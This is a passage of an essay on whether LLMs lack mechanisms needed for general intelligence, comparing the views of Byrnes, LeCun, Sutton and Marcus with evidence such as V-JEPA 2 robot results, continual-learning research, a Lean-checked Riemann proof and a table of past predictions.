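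Memory is an obvious candidate to add. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the hippocampus, which lies deeper in the brain, stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate so they don't overwrite old ones. The cortex changes gradually, more like an artificial neural network. LLMs have no counterpart to the hippocampus. Byrnes also gives a large role to structures below the cortex. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he traces human drives to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply the rewards, but he still thinks the cortex's way of learning is the part nobody has invented.

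The internal activity of language models predicts activity in the brain's language areas fairly well, which seems to support the commenter. But Byrnes warns that two different algorithms can learn similar features from the same material. For example, if the visual cortex worked like a convolutional network, which applies one small filter across a whole image, scientists who had never thought of such networks might compare the cortex with a cruder network. They might find similar features in similar layers and wrongly conclude that the two worked the same way, even though they needed different amounts of data. LLMs need far more language than children do, which gives the warning some support.

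LLMs might also discover the missing algorithm themselves, though Byrnes expects them to remain tools for human researchers, like programming libraries. He says that if LLMs did discover it, his worries wouldn't change much, because they are about the world afterwards. But it would change his forecast, because an LLM that could invent the next kind of AI would already be doing original science, and the world would have had much more warning than he predicts.

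### The argument against LLMs in 2026

Byrnes has not changed his mind about the main point. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he still discussed brain-like AGI as a qualitatively different next generation of AI. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he supplied part of the argument that he had left out the year before.

Byrnes imagines an LLM-like network that watches another program learn an Atari video game by trial and error, from its first random moves to expert play. Developers then freeze the network's parameters. The frozen network might imitate expert play well, but to imitate the learning, it would have to compute what millions of updates do to the other program's parameters without changing its own. Byrnes thinks no practical network can do this, and that the only way to get the result is to run the updates.

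He draws the same distinction for human careers. A 15-year-old could not use a set of notes to replace the 20 years it takes to become an expert, just as no amount of text in its prompt would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5. He says that a data centre full of real geniuses, sealed off from the world for 100 simulated years, would develop new sciences, but he doubts that LLMs with fixed parameters would.

This is a good argument against relying on longer inputs and better notes, but developers don't have to keep the parameters fixed. A commenter pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana published in February 2026. In this method, one network turns a document directly into a small update to an LLM's parameters. Byrnes says this isn't what he means by continual learning, which has to keep building on itself for years. He leaves open whether someone could build such a system around an LLM, and tells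 readers not to conclude from the post that LLMs can't reach superintelligence. His published argument therefore supports a much weaker claim than "not ever".

Some newer evidence also counts against his view. In 2023 he wrote that the most important human advantage was "not knowing how to do a task, and then figuring it out". GPT-6 Astra has since worked out unfamiliar games in as few moves as people need, as long as its harness preserved its reasoning, so an LLM can now do this over short periods. He now accepts that future LLMs might match what sealed-off geniuses could do in a minute, and bases his argument on what those geniuses could do in a century.

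Nothing current systems have done refutes that version. The best models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and nobody has reported an AI that built a billion-dollar company alone. But an LLM-based system may do these things later, and no existing benchmark runs long enough to test a claim about decades of learning. Byrnes says the ability is hard to test with any particular task because the AI may already know how to do that task.

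Byrnes's sealed data centre, which he describes again in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, suggests a smaller test that developers could run. They could remove a whole field from a model's training data, leave copies of the model to work on the field's basic problems for a few months, and see whether the copies kept making progress or stalled. Steady progress would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view. A stall would support his view of LLMs, but it wouldn't show that a better algorithm fits on a graphics card. To show that, someone would have to find the algorithm, which Byrnes forecasts may not happen until 2050.

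## World models, learning from experience and symbolic reasoning

Byrnes thinks LLMs lack a learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. Other critics are more specific about what is missing. LeCun thinks an AI has to plan with a model that predicts the effects of its actions. Sutton thinks it has to keep learning from its own actions and rewards. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks need explicit symbols and rules. None of these claims about what AGI requires includes an amount of computation that would be enough to produce it.

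According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, LeCun considers LLMs a dead end and left Meta to build world models at AMI Labs. He objects to the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised, and he prefers "advanced machine intelligence", which gave AMI Labs its name. He still wants to build machines with human-level abilities, so his objection to the term doesn't change his claim about LLMs.

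### Predicting a scene without drawing it

A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. A system with one can compare the likely results of several actions before taking any. LeCun thinks text leaves out too much of the world to teach a system such a model. Predicting video pixel by pixel requires too much detail, because a system has to guess things nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

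His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts representations, which are lists of numbers that a network computes to summarise its input. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a system at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. Training repeats these steps:

- A program cuts a short clip into small blocks and hides some of them.
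- A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into representations.
- A second network, the predictor, receives these representations and the positions of the hidden blocks. It predicts the representations of the hidden blocks.
- A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the target representations.
- The training program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the error.

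error = average over hidden blocks of |predicted representation − target representation|

If the encoder produced the same numbers for every clip, the predictor would always be right but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this useless solution to the formula "collapse". V-JEPA 2 avoids it by never adjusting the copy directly to make the targets easier to predict. The copy's parameters are a moving average of the encoder's past parameters, so the targets lag behind the encoder.

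That works in practice, but a collapsed encoder would still get a perfect score under the formula. Other methods explicitly prevent collapse. VICReg, which LeCun co-developed, adds a penalty when representations vary too little across inputs. LeJEPA, which he and Randall Balestriero published in 2025, pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution, which a constant output can't have.

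### What V-JEPA 2 did with a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 at first only filled in missing parts of videos. To make it predict the effects of actions, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video. The resulting version, V-JEPA 2-AC, takes the current camera image and a proposed movement and predicts the representation of the image a quarter of a second later.

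The program plans from a photograph of the goal. It samples 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each and keeps the movements whose predicted results are closest to the goal's representation. It then samples new movements around the best ones, for ten rounds in all, and the robot makes the movement the program settles on. The camera takes another image, and the program plans again.

Assran and colleagues tested this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each. They compared it with Octo, which imitates recorded robot movements, and in one laboratory also with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator that they adapted to predict the results of the arm's movements.

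| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | Not tested | 60% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | Not tested | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
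| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed the cup in 16 of 20 trials and Octo in 3, a difference too large to be luck. V-JEPA 2-AC also took 16 seconds to choose a movement, while Cosmos took four minutes and considered only a tenth as many movements. Considering the same number would have taken Cosmos about 40 minutes per movement. Predicting representations therefore has a practical advantage over generating video.

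However, the planning covered only a very short span. In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems looked only one movement ahead. For picking up and placing an object, people supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, so they had already worked out the overall plan. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

The V-JEPA 2 paper reports that V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach, because each one builds on the last. LeCun made a similar argument against LLMs in 2023, using the same arithmetic as Barak's estimate of how small error rates add up over many steps. Reasoning models have since weakened this argument, because they can correct their mistakes along the way. V-JEPA 2-AC similarly limits its errors by observing the scene again after every movement.

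The results also don't settle whether robots need a JEPA. Octo was a weak baseline by 2025. In April of that year, the company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, built on a model pretrained on images and text. Robots running π0.5 tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

V-JEPA 2 benefited from scale too. More video, a larger encoder, longer training and higher resolution together raised its average score on six recognition tests by 4 points, to 88.2%. It did especially well at predicting what a cook would do one second later. The right action was among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for a system built on a much larger language model. But the researchers connected it to an LLM to make it answer questions about videos.

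### World models since V-JEPA 2

*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes JEPA as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a JEPA that is simpler to train. It learns directly from pixels in a single process, without first training and freezing an encoder.

According to HeadTopics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots*, earlier JEPA models predict the average result of an action and miss hidden influences on the particular case. Another paper, by Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and LeCun, addresses this weakness. If a boat steers left across a river and ends up two metres further downstream than predicted, their system attributes the difference to a current and adds the same two metres to its prediction for steering right.

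Adding the separate effects of the steering and the current works only over short steps, because each effect grows in proportion to time, while the effect of their interaction grows with the square of time. Making a step one tenth as long therefore cuts the separate effects to a tenth and the interaction to a hundredth.

The researchers added a small predictor to existing encoders, including one called MAE, without retraining them. MAE had learned by reconstructing the pixels of partly hidden pictures, so this result supports planning with abstract representations but not LeCun's view that reconstructing pixels is the wrong way to learn them.

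According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, LeCun and Balestriero claimed in October 2026 to have shown that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. If that holds up, it is good evidence that size can't make up for every difference in training, though it wouldn't mean that the small model could do the LLM's work.

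AMI Labs itself has less to show so far. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion and reports that May papers from LeCun's circle supported the JEPA approach but found current models still brittle. Michael Rabbat, who helped create V-JEPA 2 and co-founded AMI, said the company was still researching and building, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. The company had disclosed no product plans or timetable.

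Competitors are building world models that do generate images. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that produces video and three-dimensional scenes, and the company says the model performs better with more training compute. PAN 2, from a university in Abu Dhabi, predicts changes in an internal representation and then turns the result back into video. The video lets people check the model's predictions against what really happens, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026).

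LLMs may also contain world models of a kind. In 2022 Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could work out from its internal activity which pieces were on which squares, and when they altered that activity, its choice of moves changed to match. Othello is far simpler than a kitchen, but the experiment shows that learning to predict sequences can produce a model of the system underlying them.

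### Sutton's case against frozen models

Sutton's main complaint about LLMs is that their parameters never change while people use them. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, he finds it odd to expect expert performance from something that no longer learns. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning.

Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, thinks LLMs illustrate it in two ways. They succeeded because they could use enormous computation, but they rely on text that people wrote, which is finite. He therefore sees them as another case in which human knowledge helps at first and later holds researchers back. He calls LLMs an amazing breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence.

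His argument that continual learning is necessary starts from what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge can therefore only be a rough approximation, which the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

Sutton rejects synthetic data for the same reason, since any program that generates it describes a much smaller world. The interviewer objected that self-driving cars learn successfully in simulators. Javed answered that engineers keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it, and that an agent should build and correct its own simulator. His argument is a good reason to automate the engineers' work, but weaker evidence that LLMs can't do it.

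Sutton set out a similar view in 2025 in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind. They argue that progress from human data alone is slowing, according to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025). A set of notes by biagioantonelli (2025) reproduces the four features they expect of future agents:

- They will live in a continuous stream of experience instead of short conversations.
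- They will act on and observe their environment directly, not only through dialogue with people.
- Their rewards will come from the results of their actions, not from people's advance judgement of those actions.
- They will plan and reason about their experience, and not only in human terms.

A health assistant of this kind might follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and get its reward from measurements such as resting heart rate.

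### Forgetting and how to prevent it

Developers can't just leave training switched on. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters, so changing them to learn one thing can damage another. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a network that learns French and then trains only on German may lose its French. According to Javed, updating all of an LLM's parameters after each new example soon ruins its earlier knowledge.

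Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". The first part of his cure concerns the step size, which sets how far a parameter moves in response to an error:

new value = old value − step size × slope of the error

Most training programs use a similar step size throughout the network. Sutton wants each parameter to have its own step size, which the system would learn. If a parameter that is important for French has a step size of 0.00001 and an unused one has 0.1, the same slope moves the unused one ten thousand times as far. The network can then learn German mostly by changing unused parameters.

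The second part keeps the network able to learn new things. Ordinary training begins with random parameters, but their initial variety gradually disappears. Continual backpropagation restores some of it by repeatedly resetting a few little-used units to random values, and ordinary training then determines which of them are useful.

Dohare, Sutton and colleagues tested this part in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish two image categories, then another two, and so on. With ordinary training, its accuracy on new pairs fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th pair, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Continual backpropagation prevented the decline. The experiment didn't measure whether the network remembered old pairs, so it is evidence about only the second half of the cure. Nobody has shown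 that the whole cure works in a network the size of an LLM.

### The OaK design

OaK stands for Options and Knowledge. An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, such as "walk until you reach the door". Sutton's design runs through a cycle:

- The agent learns which actions bring reward.
- It invents features that describe its situation and ranks them by usefulness.
- For each highly ranked feature, it sets itself the problem of bringing that feature about without giving up too much reward.
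- It learns an option that solves the problem, and then a model of where the option leads.
- It plans with these models, and the results show which features deserve to stay.

In this way an agent could progress from moving its muscles to taking a plane to another city, without anyone telling it what doors or airports are. Javed compares the features to the private vocabulary that elite athletes develop for details of their own movements.

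Nobody has built a complete OaK agent. The design depends on continual deep learning, which Sutton hopes to achieve within a couple of years. He and Javed are aiming for a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, which is ambitious but not absurd if the algorithm works. Sutton estimates that computers become a hundred times more efficient in ten years, so the equivalent target today is 2,000 watts. At one byte each, a trillion parameters would need four of Nvidia's 288-gigabyte chips, which together draw several kilowatts. Storing a step size for each parameter would take still more memory.

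### Whether current agents already learn in use

LLM agents have substitutes for continual learning. They can keep a long record of what has happened, write notes to themselves or look up old files. Developers can also train the next version on what users did with the current one.

A long record works well for tasks that last hours, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Written notes preserve less information, and Astra scored much lower when it could carry forward its notes but not its reasoning. An agent that relied on notes for months would have to write down everything important, including skills that are hard to put into words.

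Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk by watching their feet. They have to replace something that had been true since infancy, and it is hard to imagine doing that with a written reminder.

Some developers change the parameters of models already in use. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, updates some of its models with data from large numbers of users, and Javed accepts this as continual learning. He objects that one person can't teach a private copy something specific, because an update from so few examples would damage the rest of what the model has learned. He also thinks his algorithms could train an LLM, though developers would have to train a new one from scratch. The learning mechanism that Sutton's side says is missing could therefore turn out to be an addition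 to LLMs.

So current agents already have a working substitute for Sutton's proposed mechanism on short tasks, but nobody has shown that they have one for skills that take months to learn. Companies could test this by giving an agent the same job for six months with its parameters fixed and comparing its improvement with a new employee's. If the agent improved as much, Sutton's mechanism would be unnecessary for that job.

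### Symbols and rules

Marcus's argument goes back to experiments in the 1990s. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it got the last digit wrong. A rule such as "output = x" contains a variable, so it works for any number, but the network had learned only what its examples had in common. Marcus concludes that reliable AI needs both learned representations and explicit symbols, a combination known as neurosymbolic AI.

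Someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a property that philosophers call systematicity. Eponon and colleagues defend the related view that nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees this property. They cite models that solve competition mathematics but fail when they have to chain two primary-school problems together. They compare techniques such as step-by-step reasoning to the special assumptions that Ptolemy added to make an Earth-centred astronomy fit the observed motions of the planets.

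Symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa describes a symbolic machine whose program lets it write "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John". Adding symbols to a network therefore won't make it systematic unless it also has the right rules for using them.

Networks can also learn to be more systematic. A test called SCAN checks whether a network that knows "jump" and "walk twice" can work out "jump twice", and early networks mostly failed. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained an ordinary transformer on a long series of small invented languages, after which it got nearly all of the commonly used SCAN tests right. The transformer had no built-in rules, but its training was designed to teach this ability.

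The clearest success for Marcus's side is AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in 2024. A language model suggests extra points and lines to draw, and a symbolic program deduces everything that follows from them. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, compared with 25.9 for the average gold medallist. The symbolic program alone solved 14, and GPT-4 solved none.

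Programming tools offer the same benefit in everyday use. In 2025 researchers at Apple asked reasoning models to write out every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the number of moves needed roughly doubles with each extra disc. The models failed completely once there were enough discs. But many LLMs can write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs, and a computer can run it without error.

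### The Riemann hypothesis as a hard case

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He developed it with the company's LLM, Claude, and published it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two Lean organisations certified the 17 million lines of code a day later.

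According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics. Several programs checked the steps. Lean can't check whether the code states the intended problem, so the organisations also used two tools to compare the theorem with the version in Mathlib, the standard Lean library. Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis, not the more general one that Alpöge also claims. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

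This partly vindicates Marcus, because exact symbolic checking turned an LLM's output into knowledge that people can rely on. Nobody could have checked so long an argument by hand in a day, and few mathematicians would have accepted it from Claude unchecked.

But it does little to support the stronger claim that the network itself needs symbolic machinery. Lean can verify a proof without being able to find one. Mathematicians also use Lean, and nobody concludes from this that their brains lack a component. Claude handles formal symbols well enough that it later helped shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, thezvi reports in *AI #196*.

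Earlier evidence counts more directly against the strong claim. In July 2025, experimental LLMs from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a proof checker. People still had to mark the proofs, but the models found them without a symbolic system. Marcus's best defence is that such models remain unreliable on other problems, but that concerns how often they fail rather than what they can do.

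Sutton can accept the Riemann proof without changing his position, because he says mathematics and board games are special in having rules that are known in advance. The hard part, he says, is learning a model of the world and then planning with it. At first he said no AI system did this, but Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models that use abstractions the system has discovered for itself.

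The narrower claim is easier to defend but still open to challenge. MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that Silver helped create, learned a model of Go, chess and Atari games and used it to plan. V-JEPA 2-AC also plans with a model it learned. Sutton and Javed could answer that these systems predict one small step at a time, whereas OaK would discover larger steps such as "reach the door".

### Who gets the credit

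People who disagree about what general intelligence requires can all cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems in Lean, as support for their view. In 2024 it solved three Olympiad problems and helped DeepMind reach the silver-medal standard. TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* reports that Silver and Sutton date the "era of experience" from AlphaProof because it learned by trial and error. Marcus welcomed it as neurosymbolic because it worked with a proof checker. Someone who thinks scale is enough can point out that it was a large neural network that used a great deal of computation.

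Zeng and colleagues' Schema harness has an LLM write a game's rules as a program, test them in play and plan with them. It fits even more accounts, because it includes LeCun's, Sutton's and Marcus's ideas in some form, although the LLM's parameters never change.

The trouble comes from how loosely or strictly people describe a mechanism.

| Proposal | Loose version | What already meets it | Strict version | What gets by without it |
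|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the results of actions | MuZero, the Schema harness | Learns only by predicting abstract representations | π0.5, for household tasks |
| Learning from experience | Improves through trial, error and reward | Reasoning models | Updates its parameters throughout its life | GPT-6 Astra, for unfamiliar games |
| Symbolic reasoning | Uses code or a proof checker | AlphaProof, many LLM agents | Has rules built into its design | The Olympiad models of 2025 |

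If the missing mechanisms are defined loosely, developers have already found them, and AGI might need only more of the same. Under stricter definitions, LLMs and systems built on them keep succeeding at tasks that seemed to require the missing mechanism. These successes don't refute the claim that AGI will need it, because none of these systems is an AGI, but they remove much of the evidence offered for that claim.

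Some critics avoid the problem by judging machines on how they work. Overmann grants that combinations of current methods may pass purely behavioural tests of AGI, but he still wants a different architecture because the brain uses far less energy and learns from single experiences. No test score could prove him wrong, but this changes the question from what machines can do to which kind of machine is better.

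A more useful approach is to remove the mechanism and see what fails. AlphaGeometry's results are convincing because each half of the system did much worse alone. LeCun and Sutton could each make a similar case by training two systems with the same data and computation, one with their proposed mechanism and one without, and naming beforehand a task that the system without it should fail.

### Predictions that have come due

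Critics of LLMs have often named tasks that the models couldn't do. In 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the drinker died. By 2022 newer versions of GPT-3 handled many such examples correctly. Marcus replied that developers can fix published examples without fixing the cause. His reply is fair, but it means that no list of solved examples could change his mind.

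Predictions with dates or definite tests are easier to judge.

| Made | By | Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | LeCun | No model trained only on text, however large, will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong as a test of answers: chatbots soon explained it correctly |
| May 2022 | Marcus | By the end of 2029, AI will manage at most two of five feats, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen | Open |
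| March 2024 | Marcus | No massive advance in 2024, and no GPT-5 or a disappointing one | Right about GPT-5, doubtful about the rest because of o1 |
| January 2025 | Marcus | No AGI in 2025 | Right by most definitions |
| January 2025 | LeCun | Within three to five years, nobody sensible will use LLMs as the central part of an AI system | Open until 2028 to 2030 |

Sutton has mostly given probabilities, such as a one-in-four chance of human-level AI by 2030, which a single outcome can't prove wrong.

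LeCun could object that answering a question about a table isn't the same as understanding how objects move. He would then need another test, preferably one that a robot must pass. The list is short, and I have weighed claims of different difficulty together.

 

Even so, the failed forecasts were that LLMs would never learn some particular thing, and the ones that held up were that AGI or a new model wouldn't arrive within a year. Marcus's five feats for 2029 are a better test than either kind of forecast. One is to turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and the Riemann proof suggests that AI is already close. Another, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, would be a better test of LeCun's claim because it requires planning with real objects over many steps.
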